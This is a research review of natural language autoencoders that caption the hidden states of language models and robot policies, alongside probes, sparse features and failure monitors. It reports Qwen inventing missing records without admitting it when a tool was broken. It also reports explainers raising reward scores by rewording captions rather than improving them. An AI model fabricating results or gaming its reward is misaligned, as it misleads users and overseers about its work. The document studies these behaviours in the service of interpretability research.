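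*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tests some claims of this kind in cases with known answers. In one test, Qwen3-8B sees 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the correct option, then a final question with the square beside a wrong one. The researchers ran the final question several times with and without the misleading square, so they knew whether the square had caused the model's error. A judge then had to determine whether it had, using a caption of the hidden state at the last square.

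Scores on this test stopped improving after 100 of the 500 training rounds, and changes to the training method didn't help. One explanation is that the hidden state contains little information about what the model would have done without the hint. The paper cites related work by Karvonen and colleagues, in which NLAs and similar tools were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether changing the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

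Another test gave Qwen clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken. The researchers kept the cases where Qwen invented the missing information without admitting it, then checked whether the captions revealed this, for instance by mentioning "mock license records". The check wrongly flagged captions from honest transcripts only about 1% of the time. But results differed so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use this test to compare NLAs.

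Captions might also reveal reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Hu and Greenblatt tested this on maths problems that a model answered without showing its working, and *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* includes a similar test with 4,913 problems. The NLA captions the hidden state just before Qwen answers, and a judge checks whether any of five captions mentions a plausible technique, such as Vieta's formula. The score on this test is one of those that fell with longer training.

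Even a high score wouldn't show whether the captions were faithful, because the judge has no information about how Qwen reached its answer. As in Chalnev's arithmetic example, the explainer could identify the problem and describe the usual way to solve it, whether or not Qwen solved it that way.

The answers are firmer in the paper's tests of hidden knowledge, which cover a blogger's age, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. Across 32 ways of asking, Qwen usually guessed these more accurately from the captions than from the text itself. The captions therefore contained useful information despite their errors.

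### What the proposed remedies fix

Lek and colleagues change the training signal. Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstruction model a noisy copy of the hidden state as well as the caption. If *x* is the rescaled state and *ε* is random noise, the noisy copy is

x_t = a_t x + b_t ε

where the weights a_t and b_t set the amount of noise. The reconstruction model uses the caption to help remove the noise, and the explainer's reward depends on how well this works across many noise levels.

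Flow-NLA gives credit for captions like "the arm is moving sideways", which don't improve a reconstruction that averages left and right. The noisy state might be consistent with both right and up, and the caption would rule out up. In the paper's version, with four equally likely directions, such a caption scores about log 2, or 0.69 nats, higher than an uninformative one.

Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported claims on all three language models, with little change in how well a judge could identify properties of the text:

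| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims: standard → Flow-NLA | Correct answers about the text: standard → Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% → 71.9% | 79.7% → 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% → 60.8% | 84.2% → 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% → 72.8% | 77.5% → 78.4% |

On two of the three models, the captions became slightly less useful for predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. Most claims still lacked support, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward can favour unsupported wording. The drawer code would also score as well as plain English under Flow-NLA, because it would use "The drawer is open" for exactly the states that plain English describes as "The gripper is closed".

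*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* rewards accuracy directly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores each caption against the preceding text and four continuations sampled from the model, and this score accounts for about half of the variation in the explainer's reward. Using this reward throughout training made the captions vague. For a text about a university's Korean-language event, one caption described an "academic event or presentation announcement" and was tentative about the rest. Using the reward for only the last 50 rounds made claims about the text more accurate without making the captions much vaguer. However, the captions became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had injected into the model.

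This reward doesn't improve claims about the model's inner workings, because the judge ignores claims it can't check. For a robot, it could do harm by teaching the explainer to describe the real scene even when the policy has encoded the scene wrongly.

Rewarding the explainer for grounded claims hasn't worked so far. Dingeto tried two ways of doing this, and in both the explainer raised its score by restructuring sentences. An independent audit found no improvement. Choosing the most truthful of five captions lowered the share of false claims only from 74.7% to 68.8%.

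Dingeto had more success with RECAP, which trains the target model instead of the explainer. Small linear predictors read chosen facts from a hidden state, and the model learns to keep those facts readable while it learns its usual task:

total loss = language-modelling loss + w × prediction loss

In the story experiments, RECAP eliminated the codes in all five runs, and captions from new explainers gave the chosen facts almost perfectly. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, the share of stated context words that were true rose from 6% to about 44%. The captions still contained only part of the information that could be extracted from the same states with a probe.

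RECAP covers only facts that the developers choose in advance, and most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors. Like *Fast-ThinkAct*, RECAP changes the policy, so it can't explain the failures of a policy already in use. RECAP also doesn't show that the policy acts on the readable facts, since replacing the hidden states barely changed Pythia's behaviour.

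Šekrst and Geld propose changing how researchers report captions, without changing the training. Researchers would report claims that identify a state separately from claims about what it does, and would treat the second kind as hypotheses until they had tested them by intervening on the model. This wouldn't make the captions more accurate, but readers could see which claims the reconstruction score supports.

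### Claims a simulator could check

A simulator stores the position of every object and the forces between them, so a researcher could check many robot captions automatically:

| Claim | Record to compare it with |
|---|---|
| "The gripper is open." | Joint readings |
| "The basket is to the right of the can." | Object positions |
| "The fingers are touching the can." | Contact forces |
| "The gripper is about to close." | The next 50 movements that π0.5 generates |

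A caption that doesn't match the first three records would be wrong about the scene, but it might still be right about the hidden state. If a caption puts the bowl 3 cm too close, the error may come from the explainer or from the policy's own estimate of where the bowl is. A probe for the bowl's position could help distinguish these cases.

No simulator record can settle a claim like "The policy plans to fetch the carton after it drops the can in the basket." If the robot later goes to the carton, the policy may have made that choice only after releasing the can. π0.5's generated subtasks are on record, but they cover only the current step. Even if the robot fetched the carton every time in a hundred simulator restarts from the same moment, that would show what the policy tends to do, not whether this hidden state contains the plan. Claims about reasons, such as "The arm is slowing down because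 the can looks unstable", have the same problem.

Šekrst and Geld suggest using the error rate on checkable claims as a minimum for the error rate on claims that can't be checked. If 30% of a robot explainer's claims about positions were wrong, a researcher would assume that at least 30% of its claims about plans were wrong too. This is a sensible default, but nobody has measured whether explainers make more mistakes about plans than about positions.

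## Testing whether the captioned content controls the robot

A simulator can confirm that a caption is right about the scene, and a probe can help confirm that it is right about the hidden state. The caption may still describe information that the policy encodes but never uses to move the robot. To find out whether the policy acts on the captioned content, researchers have to change the hidden state and let the policy continue.

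The round trip can't show whether the captioned content controls the robot, because it stops at the layer where the researcher recorded the state. Two policies could be identical up to layer 10 of the backbone, after which one uses the direction that represents the requested object and the other multiplies that direction by zero. Given the same inputs, they would have the same states at layer 10, so an explainer would write the same captions for both and FVE would be equal. But only the first policy would make the robot switch to the milk carton when the instruction changed.

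### Policies that encode an instruction without following it

Real policies can nearly ignore the requested object. *Encoded but Not in Control* kept each scene fixed and changed the instruction to ask for another object that was visible and within reach. The simulated tests used LIBERO-Object, one of four sets of ten tasks in the LIBERO benchmark. There, π0.5 went for the newly requested object in 13.0% of attempts and for the scene's original target in 86.5%. Another VLA (GR00T N1.7) and two policies that also learn to predict future video went for the original target in 96.3–98.3% of attempts. On a real robot, π0.5 went for the original target in 80.8% of attempts.

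Yet linear probes on the two VLAs' hidden states at the instruction tokens identified the new target almost perfectly. This test is easy to pass, because the instruction names the new target and a probe could probably recognize the name from the word embeddings alone. But the result does show that the policies had not lost the information.

The instruction also matters to π0.5 in some situations. Replacing it with a random sentence cut success from 98.0% to 11.7% on LIBERO-Goal and from 98.2% to 64.9% on LIBERO-Object. The difference probably comes from the training data. The LIBERO-Goal tasks share one scene, so the policy needs the instruction to choose between them, while each LIBERO-Object scene goes with one target, so the policy can usually choose correctly from the image. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* found the same pattern in four of the five VLAs it tested, which gave the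 instruction less weight than the image whenever the scene alone identified the goal.

*Encoded but Not in Control* does not claim to identify the mechanism. By the paper's attention-based measure, instruction tokens supplied about a quarter of the input to π0.5's action expert on LIBERO and under 2% on another simulated benchmark. In one example, the instruction asked for BBQ sauce, but attention from those words stayed on the tomato sauce, which the robot then picked up.

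For that rollout, an explainer could write "The target is the BBQ sauce". The caption would match the instruction and the probe's output, and it could help the reconstruction, but anyone who used it to predict the grasp would be wrong. "The instruction names the BBQ sauce" would be a safer caption.

The action expert also contains information that can be read out but has little control over the task. In π0.5, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* picked the 20 of the expert's 1,024 coordinates that best separated four tasks at its last layer. A classifier could tell the tasks apart with 71.9% accuracy. The paper then copied those 20 coordinates from a rollout of one task into a rollout of another. On three of five task pairs, the robot still completed its original task every time, and on a fourth it did so 67% of the time. Copying all 1,024 coordinates reduced the success rate to zero on four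 of the five pairs.

### Replacing a state with its reconstruction

One way to test the captions is to make the policy run on them. For the soup-can task, a researcher could do this as follows:

1. Run the policy in a simulator and pause it at the chosen layer and token.
2. Have the explainer caption the hidden state *h*, and have the reconstruction model turn the caption into *R*(*c*).
3. Rescale *R*(*c*) to the length of *h*, because the pair works with vectors of length one.
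4. Put the rescaled vector in place of *h* and let the remaining layers compute the next movements.
5. Let the robot carry out the movements, then repeat the procedure with the new camera image until the rollout ends.

The simulator can wait while the explainer writes, which a real arm in the middle of a grasp can't easily do.

If the robot succeeds about as often as before, the captions may have kept everything the policy needed from that state. But the policy may also have needed nothing from it, since hundreds of other tokens can hold the same information. The researcher should therefore repeat the test with the mean state in place of *h*. Suppose the robot succeeds in 90% of rollouts with the original states, 65% with the reconstructions and 20% with the mean (all invented figures). The captions then preserve

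(0.65 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) ≈ 0.64

of the success that depends on the state. If the robot also succeeded 90% of the time with the mean state, the test would say nothing about the captions.

The closest published evidence comes from SAEs, which also compress a hidden state and rebuild it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* replaced the hidden states of five VLAs with SAE reconstructions as they ran on LIBERO. In one condition, the SAE rebuilt each token's state separately. In another, it rebuilt the average over all tokens, and the researchers used that one vector at every position.

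| Policy and part | Success with original states | Rebuilt token by token | One rebuilt average |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, action expert | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA, action expert | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5, action transformer | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

(OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements.)

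An SAE trained on averaged states can have an excellent reconstruction score and still ruin a rollout, because its training penalizes only errors in the average, not the loss of whatever the averaging removed. An NLA trained on averaged states would have the same problem. Its caption could describe the average perfectly but omit how the 50 action tokens differ. In π0.5, those differences presumably include which of the next 50 movements each token is for.

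An averaged caption could still be useful despite these results. Putting one vector at 50 positions erases every difference between them, so some of the damage comes from the way the researchers wrote the average back. In small tests on other policies, they kept the original states and added only the SAE's edit. Success with averages then rose from 0% to 73.3% on OpenVLA-OFT and from 2.0% to 82.0% on GR00T. They have no such result for π0.5. The damage also depends on the layer. When one average replaced every position in the last four layers of π0.5's backbone, the robot still succeeded in 60–85% of rollouts, compared with 87.5% normally, but it almost never succeeded when the replacement was in earlier backbone layers.

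A caption of an averaged state could therefore be a fair summary of a late backbone layer. In the expert, the caption could be true on average, but it couldn't replace the states that produce the movement.

Even separate reconstructions can fail when they explain most of the variance. The researchers' SAEs for the original OpenVLA explained 87–96% of it, yet using their reconstructions reduced the success rate to 0% at every layer except the last. A small error can change which bin OpenVLA picks for a movement, and each choice affects later ones. The NLAs for Claude models explain less of the variance than these SAEs, so replacing every state in a layer with an NLA's reconstruction would probably stop a robot like OpenVLA from working, even if the captions were accurate. Replacing the state of one token at a time would disrupt the robot less, but might not visibly change what it does.

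### Editing a caption and adding the difference

A gentler intervention keeps the original state and changes only what one claim contributes to it. The researcher edits the caption *c* to get *c*′, reconstructs both, and adds the difference to the state. Let *e* be the part of the state that the round trip misses, so that *h* = *R*(*c*) + *e*. Then

h + R(c′) − R(c) = R(c′) + e

The policy keeps *e*, including any details about the movement that no caption could express. Errors that the two reconstructions share also cancel.

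Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the language model Claude Opus 4.6. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus normally finished the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before Opus wrote the second line, the caption mentioned a rabbit several times, so the researchers suspected that Opus had planned the rhyme.

They replaced every reference to the rabbit rhyme in the caption. "Rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". They reconstructed both captions and took the difference, Δ = *R*(*c*′) − *R*(*c*). They then added Δ to the hidden state at the line break only, with its length set by a strength α:

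h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

When α was large enough, Opus stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house", at about equal rates. One new line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering worked about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may only partly survive the reconstruction.

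In a toy setting, they used the same method to change which responses Opus expected to earn a reward.

These results show that the difference between two captions can give a direction that changes what Opus writes. They are weaker evidence that the original caption correctly described a plan, because adding a vector can also introduce content that a state never had. A useful control would be to add the same Δ at a position whose caption doesn't mention a rabbit. If Opus still wrote about a mouse, the success at the line break would be little evidence of what Opus had planned there.

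For the soup can, the researcher would put a milk carton on the table, change "soup can" to "milk carton" in the caption, and check whether the arm moves toward the carton. Three comparisons would help to interpret the result:

- A random vector of the same length shows how much any disturbance of that size changes the movement.
- A paraphrase that keeps "soup can" shows how much the wording matters.
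- A change to an unrelated claim, such as the colour of the table, shows whether any factual edit has the same effect.

This test can also detect the private code about a drawer, which the reconstruction score can't. If "The drawer is open" stands for a closed gripper, changing the caption to "The drawer is shut" should make the gripper open. The edit would control the robot, but the movement would have nothing to do with a drawer.

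### Copying states between rollouts

Nobody appears to have tried caption editing on a robot policy, but researchers have tested whether they can control one by copying or adding real hidden states. These tests show where an edited caption might work.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* first tested π0.5 with an empty prompt. The policy succeeded in 5.8% of rollouts on LIBERO-Goal, 31.6% on LIBERO-Object and 55.0% on LIBERO-Spatial, compared with around 90% normally. In smaller batches of 50 rollouts, the researchers kept the prompt empty and inserted backbone states from a run with the normal instruction. This restored 88% of the lost success on the Goal tasks, 69% on the Object tasks and 62% on the Spatial tasks, although the Spatial gain could have been chance. The instruction's effect on π0.5 therefore passes through states that researchers can copy. In OpenVLA-OFT, a similar insertion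 restored only 14–15% of the lost success.

A further experiment is closer to editing a caption, because it adds a single direction. The researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same number of tokens. They recorded the backbone's states at those positions under the real instruction and under the filler, then averaged the difference between them into one vector. Adding this vector at layer 2 of the backbone made π0.5 complete the chosen task in most rollouts:

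| Condition | Rollouts that completed the chosen task |
|---|---|
| Real instruction | 139 of 150 |
| Filler, no change | 12 of 150 |
| Filler plus the task's direction | 113 of 150 |
| Filler plus a random direction of the same size | 6 of 150 |
| Filler plus another task's direction | 2 of 150 |

This experiment is the clearest evidence that a readable kind of content, the goal, controls a robot policy, because the scene contained several possible goals and only the correct direction produced the correct one. However, the researchers computed the direction from rollouts in the same scene, so it restored a goal that π0.5 could already reach there, and no instruction specified a different goal. Changing the goal from "soup can" to "milk carton" while the instruction still specifies "soup can" would be harder.

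The result for the expert is more dramatic but easier to overrate. The researchers recorded states from the expert's last two layers during task A, then inserted them step by step while the robot faced the scene for task B. In 99.6% of 1,968 rollouts, the robot's movements matched task A's more closely than task B's. With random vectors of the same length, the movements were closer to task A's in 45.5% of 200 rollouts, about the rate expected by chance.

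Much of this follows from where the researchers inserted the states. Only the output layer comes after the expert's last layer, so replacing all of the last layer's states fixes the predicted movement whatever the camera shows. The researchers confirmed that, with matched noise, the inserted states reproduced the recorded action exactly. A replay of task A's movements would go to task A's coordinates however the policy had originally worked them out, although the researchers interpret the result as evidence that the expert holds a motor program tied to coordinates on the table.

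The same caution applies to their test on a real UR10e arm. The researchers moved the object 10–15 cm from its recorded position and inserted the recorded states into the policy. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position, where it closed on air or on whichever block was now there. Without the inserted states, the arm reached the moved object.

An ordinary test without inserted states gives better evidence that π0.5 relies on familiar positions. Its success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38% on a version of LIBERO that moves the objects. The caption "The arm is moving to the soup can" may therefore be misleading, because the arm could be moving to the place where the can usually stands, and the two movements are the same unless the can has been moved.

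### Which layer and token to caption

The best place to read the goal in π0.5 seems to be the instruction tokens in an early layer. Adding the task's direction worked at layers 2 and 5, but an initial pilot found nothing that worked at layers 9 and 13. In MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, however, the narrow band of layers that supplies the action expert is in the middle-to-late backbone. These findings are compatible if information about the goal moves from the instruction tokens to other positions by the middle of the backbone, but no experiment has traced that movement in π0.5.

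If so, the state in the soup-can example, which comes from the last instruction token in a middle layer, is a poor choice for explaining which object the robot will pick up. The state may still contain "soup can", so a caption that mentions it could be accurate, but by that layer the policy may be using a copy of the information elsewhere. Changing the caption to "milk carton" and adding the resulting difference at that token might not change what the robot does.

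No single position suits every policy. In SmolVLA, the goal takes a different form at each instruction token, so one averaged direction failed in all 150 attempts, while a separate vector for each position worked in 26 of 50. A caption of one token there would cover only part of the signal. X-VLA spreads the instruction into its image tokens, so an edit has to cover both the instruction and image tokens. In tests on X-VLA's first layer, adding the goal signal to token-by-token reconstructions produced the chosen task in 54 of 90 rollouts, compared with 2 of 90 when the researchers averaged the states before reconstruction and also averaged the signal. The table above shows X-VLA running better on averaged states than on separate ones, so averaging can preserve the movement while losing the instruction.

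Before training a robot NLA, researchers could therefore copy whole states between rollouts, one layer at a time, and choose a layer where copying changes the behaviour in question. This test doesn't require an explainer, and it avoids days of training on a layer the policy doesn't use for that decision.

The best place to intervene also depends on the question. An early instruction token suits "Which object will the robot go for?", and the late backbone suits questions about the scene. Interventions in the expert's last layers are the most certain to affect the movement, but their success is weak evidence that a caption explains a decision, because the policy has already made the decision before those layers.

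### Why a failed rollout is hard to interpret

When an edit to a language model partly works, the completion usually shows which part worked. "That of a mouse in a house of a cat" is a poor line, but the word "mouse" clearly came from the edit. When a robot misses both the can and the carton, it is much harder to tell what the edit did.

Errors build up during a rollout. Each movement changes the next camera image, so a slightly wrong reach puts the gripper in a position that was rare in the policy's training data, and the next movement may be worse. If a task takes eight chunks of movement and each has a 95% chance of going well, the task succeeds about 66% of the time (0.95⁸). The SAE tests on π0.5 fit this pattern. Rebuilding the expert's states token by token lowered the success rate by 2.8 percentage points on LIBERO-Spatial but by 15.7 on LIBERO-10, which has longer tasks.

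The changed state may also be so unusual that the policy breaks down, whatever the change was meant to represent. Random vectors in π0.5's expert cut success from 95% to 30% on the Goal tasks and from 92% to 0% on the Object tasks. A drop in success after a caption edit is therefore almost no evidence about the caption. When the researchers mixed 25% of task A's expert states with 75% of the current ones, the robot failed 16 of 35 rollouts, but only four of the 35 looked like task A. With an even mix, 34 of 35 rollouts looked like task A.

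A specific new behaviour is far more informative than a failure, because random damage rarely makes an arm move to a particular object, such as the milk carton. This holds even when the inserted states are unusual. Only 0.4% of the states that the researchers inserted at the expert's second-to-last layer fell within the normal range, by a statistical measure of distance from ordinary states, yet the arm still followed a recognizable path.

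The results also depend on how behaviour is measured. On a few LIBERO-10 rollouts with inserted states, the direction of each movement was closer to task A's in 95.8% of cases, but the shape of the whole path was closer in only 45.8%. The researchers attribute the gap to rollouts that ended early. On the UR10e, inserted states made the robot complete the other task in only 18 of 26 attempts for one direction of the task switch. But they changed its target in every attempt, since the arm always started toward the correct object and turned away only after failing to grasp a soft toy.

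Replacing states in an action expert creates a further problem, because the expert starts from random noise. Suppose the inserted states make it predict the difference *ω*_A − *a*_A from the recorded run, while the current run started from different noise, *ω*_B. Subtracting the prediction gives

ω_B − (ω_A − a_A) = a_A + (ω_B − ω_A)

The robot carries out the recorded movement plus the difference between two random draws. In a simulated check, this produced errors of 2.18 and 3.73 in an action of size 1.03. On the UR10e, the researchers had to reuse the recorded noise.

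A caption would make this worse, because it can't list the noise. If reconstructions replaced the states at every action token in the last layers, the expert could at best predict the average difference for that caption. The noise averages to zero, so the prediction would be roughly −*a*. The result would be *a* + *ω*_B, the right movement with all of the starting noise still in it, so the robot would fail even if the caption described the movement perfectly.

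Replacing backbone states avoids this problem because they don't depend on the noise. Caption editing mostly avoids it too, because the original state stays in place. In either case, a researcher can run the policy with and without the change, using the same noise, and compare the next 50 movements before the robot carries any out. This comparison shows the direct effect of the change, before errors build up. A full rollout can then show whether the effect is large enough to change which object ends up in the basket.

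## What captions leave out and what probes and sparse features recover

A caption can name the object a robot will pick up, but the robot also needs a precise position, a wrist angle and the right moment to close the gripper. A caption like "The gripper is about to close on the soup can" gives these only roughly or not at all.

### Why movement strains a caption

Locating a point to the nearest millimetre in a one-metre cube takes log₂(10⁹), or about 30 bits, because there are 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 possible positions. Describing the point as "low, on the left, near the front" takes 3 bits, because it picks one of the eight regions made by cutting the cube in half along each axis.

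Nine digits are enough to write the position to the millimetre, so text can carry it. However, training would barely reward an explainer for writing them. Suppose the gripper is equally likely to be anywhere in the cube, and the hidden state encodes each coordinate along its own direction. Naming the correct half of each axis removes three quarters of the squared error in position, and each further halving removes three quarters of what is left. Three halvings take 9 bits, narrow the position to a 12.5 cm cell, and remove

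1 − (1/4)³ ≈ 98.4%

of the error. The other 21 bits can improve the reconstruction only by the remaining 1.6%, although a gripper that is several centimetres off will probably miss the can.

The explainer would also have to read the digits from the hidden state, and the evidence from language models is discouraging. Chalnev gave Qwen3-8B arithmetic problems such as "4 * 7 =" and captioned the hidden state just before the answer. The captions gave the exact answer 46% of the time for one-digit answers and never for two- or three-digit answers. They mostly mentioned the same few numbers, such as 5, 10, 12 and 15, regardless of the problem. Yet a linear probe on the same states got the first digit of every two-digit answer right, so the explainer missed information that the states contained.

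Even if the caption has the right digits, the reconstruction model would have to turn "412 mm" and "413 mm" into slightly different vectors. Nobody appears to have tested whether it can.

A caption needs far more digits to describe a whole movement than a position. If each of π0.5's next 50 movements has seven numbers, the caption would have to list 350, or 1,050 digits at three digits each. Neighbouring movements are usually similar, so a compressed description could be much shorter, but it would no longer read like ordinary language.

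Captions also leave out exact timing. The 50 movements cover about a second, so each lasts roughly 20 milliseconds. The caption "about to close" doesn't indicate which movement closes the gripper, and specifying that would take about 5.6 bits (log₂ 50).

Captions also tend to separate motions that the robot has to coordinate. The caption "The arm is moving down and the wrist is turning" doesn't specify how far the wrist should have turned at each height. Some arms have seven joints, one more than they need to place and orient the hand, so even a perfect description of the hand's path doesn't determine where the elbow is.

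Information about force, by contrast, may never reach the policy. Neither OpenVLA nor π0.5 receives force readings in the designs described here. A caption like "The gripper is squeezing the can too hard" would have to be based on indirect signs, such as a dent in the can.

### Movements written as text

Robot developers have had some success putting numbers into words. In *LAP*, Zha, Hancock and colleagues introduce Language-Action Pre-training, which uses a program to convert recorded hand movements into phrases such as "move right 5cm". A vision-language backbone learns to generate these phrases from camera images and an instruction. A separate action expert learns the continuous movements, but its errors don't update the backbone, so the backbone learns about movement only through text.

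On robots not in the training data, the resulting policy succeeded in more than half of attempts on average, about twice the rate of the strongest earlier VLA. Its design follows π0.5, except that π0.5 trains its backbone on compressed numerical action tokens instead of text. The result is good evidence that a backbone can learn something useful about movement from text that gives distances in centimetres and angles in degrees. A backbone trained this way might also be a good starting point for a robot explainer, because it has already learned to write such phrases.

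But the phrases are much coarser than the movements. Each one gives only the net change over a chunk, with distances in whole centimetres. If the gripper moves down 5 cm and back up 5 cm within a chunk, the phrase includes no vertical movement. The action expert still has to supply the path and timing, and only it generates movements when the robot is running. The phrases are also predictions from the policy's inputs, so the experiments don't show that an explainer could read them from a hidden state.

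Numerical codes can have the opposite problem, keeping a movement's path but losing the word for it. In *Lost in Reconstruction*, Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026) studied action tokenizers, which turn movements into discrete codes that a VLA can predict like words. Using 27,271 recordings of a real robot arm, they trained classifiers to identify which of 17 verbs each instruction contained.

The classifiers could use the robot's movement, the first and last camera images, or both. Adding movement to the images gave 0.059 more bits of information about the verb, while adding the images to movement gave 0.282 more. Movement therefore carries a little meaning that the visible outcome doesn't. Most of its contribution came from "move" and "put". It added nothing for "fold", presumably because a folded cloth already shows what the robot did.

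The original movements carried 1.26 bits about the verb. All three kinds of tokenizer built only to reproduce the movement retained less, and the loss generally grew with compression. (Part of the drop may mean that classifiers find the codes harder to learn from, since the method measures only what a classifier can extract.)

Li, Jangir and colleagues then trained a tokenizer with the added requirement that a frozen vision-language model be able to write the instruction from the codes. Policies using this tokenizer succeeded in 71.9% of simulated attempts, compared with 42.7% for policies using the same kind of tokenizer trained without the requirement.

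An NLA also trains on reconstruction error, so the same concern applies even though its code consists of words. "Push" and "slide" may produce nearly the same reconstructed hidden state, in which case training would do little to favor the correct word. A similar extra objective might help, but requiring the caption to reveal the instruction would reward the explainer for copying the intent, so it would be safer to use a separate label for the coming movement.

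### Probes and captions on the same questions

Chalnev compared captions with linear probes on six yes-or-no questions about text, using hidden states from Qwen3-8B. Each probe took the hidden state at the last token as input. For the captions, GPT-5 answered the same question from the explainer's description of that state.

| Question | Probe accuracy | Caption accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
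| Is the person in the biography male or female? | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Is the news story about sport? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Is the sentence in the past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Is it singular or plural? | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Is the text in a given language? | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The probes also did better on every question when both methods used states from all the tokens. The explainer's language result was low partly because it was trained only on English text. A version trained on several languages reached 78.5%, still 21 points below the probe.

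The comparison favours probes in that each was trained on labelled examples of the question it had to answer, whereas the explainer was limited to 128 tokens and wasn't given the question in advance. But the methods differ in the same way in practice, and Chalnev concludes that anyone who knows the question in advance should train a probe.

The captions in this experiment were still specific to their states. Out of 1,000 candidates, the correct state was the closest match to the reconstruction from its caption 95.7% of the time. Denamganaï treats this as early evidence that training for reconstruction produces captions that identify states without describing them.

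### What probes recover from robot policies

In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on OpenVLA, π0.5 and two related policies. They used the backbone's hidden states, averaged over all tokens, to predict the robot's current pose and next action. They scored the probes with R², which is the FVE for a single quantity.

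R² ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 for the hand's position, depending on the policy, dataset and axis, and from 0.53 to 0.99 for its orientation. The gripper's state, open or closed, was almost perfectly readable. The next action was harder to predict, especially in recordings of real robots.

These scores can make the probes seem more precise than they are. If the hand's height varies with a standard deviation of 10 cm (an invented figure), an R² of 0.81 leaves a typical error of 10 × √0.19, or 4.4 cm. An R² of 0.99 leaves 1 cm, and millimetre precision would require 0.9999. The scores for π0.5 may also reflect its prompt, which contains the robot's configuration. The probes read only the backbone, so they don't show how precisely the action expert represents a movement.

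The probe directions can also change what the robot does. On a real arm running π0.5, the researchers used 50 rollouts of the unmodified policy to train a probe to predict whether the robot would grasp a coffee mug by its handle or its rim. They then added the smallest vector that brought the probe's prediction into the desired range, and the share of handle grasps rose from 14% to 74%.

Probes can sometimes be trained without human-written labels. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict how the policy's embedding of the scene would change, using later camera images to compute the correct answers. With 400 episodes, the best probes reached an R² of 0.09–0.18 for the change over one step and 0.52–0.67 over 30 steps. They did better than probes given only the current embedding. Linear probes beat small neural networks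 in 42 of 48 comparisons, although most of the differences were within the margin of error.

Molinari and colleagues interpret this as an internal model of how the world changes. Part of it may have a simpler explanation. The tasks unfold in much the same way each time, so a state that encodes the robot's progress through the task would predict many of the upcoming changes.

Probes can also help predict failures. Yang and Mokalla found in *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models* that the most useful signal from π0.5's action expert was a probe's confidence about the direction of the upcoming movement. Probes for the gripper were less useful. A caption like "The arm is moving left" would omit that confidence unless the explainer had learned to report it.

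### What sparse features recover

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* uses the robot's recorded path to identify which of an SAE's directions, or features, matter. A program approximates the hand's path with straight lines, joining as few points as it can while staying close to the path. Each rollout usually has four to seven of these points, often at moments such as a grasp or a release. The program groups similar points into events, then ranks features by how sharply their activity changes at those events.

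In OpenVLA, switching off the top-ranked features one at a time lowered the average success rate from 68.0% to 48.8%, while switching off random features had no clear effect. In π0.5, no ranking found single features that mattered much in the backbone, but in the action expert, removing a single top feature from any ranking nearly always stopped the robot from completing the task. The event ranking was therefore informative for OpenVLA but added little for π0.5.

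The same study found action-expert features that control how high the robot lifts a bowl, which a caption would probably omit. Amplifying one by 50% made the robot lift the bowl 6.1 cm higher, and another raised it by 7.2 cm, with every attempt still succeeding. The first came from the random sample, and neither has an established meaning. The events are also incomplete, since a can that slips without changing the hand's path produces no event.

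Ahmed and colleagues instead name features using a list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" and "gripper closing next", that they fix before looking at any hidden states. They name a feature after a concept if the concept is true nearly every time the feature is active, and they keep the name only if this also holds in new episodes. In π0.5, some named features correspond to decisions at one step of the coming chunk, a timing detail that captions tend to lose.

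The failure monitor tracks how long each named feature has been active and how often it switches on and off. For π0.5 in simulation, its AUROC was 0.991, compared with 0.988 for a monitor that used the whole hidden state. It detected 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful episodes. Half of its alarms came within about 10 steps of the start of the failure.

Results on a real robot were much weaker. The main version had an AUROC of 0.70 on one task and 0.60 on the other, and chance performance was within the margin of error. The operator stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, so the monitor had few frames of failure to learn from.

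The monitor also uses a language model to turn its record of named features into a short note, for example that the policy decided to close the gripper before it represented the bowl as within reach. The notes for OpenVLA matched the record on 85–89% of questions but identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases. A simple rule applied to the same record did about as well. The main limitation was the list of concepts, which didn't cover the stages that distinguish types of failure.

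Even a correctly named feature may not have the expected effect when activated. In π0.5, activating a feature named for movement in one direction reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. The same could happen with an edited caption, so a researcher should check which way the robot moves as well as whether it moves.

### What researchers have to supply in advance

| Method | What it needs | What it produces |
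|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A label or measured value for the chosen quantity at each recorded state | One number or category |
| Event-grounded SAE | Rollouts, an SAE trained on their hidden states, and events found from the hand's path | Features ranked by their link to events |
| Monitor with named features | An SAE, a labelled list of concepts, and both successful and failed attempts | An alarm and a note limited to the listed concepts |
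| NLA | Many hidden states, plausible captions for the warm start, and two large models to train | Open-ended text about any state |

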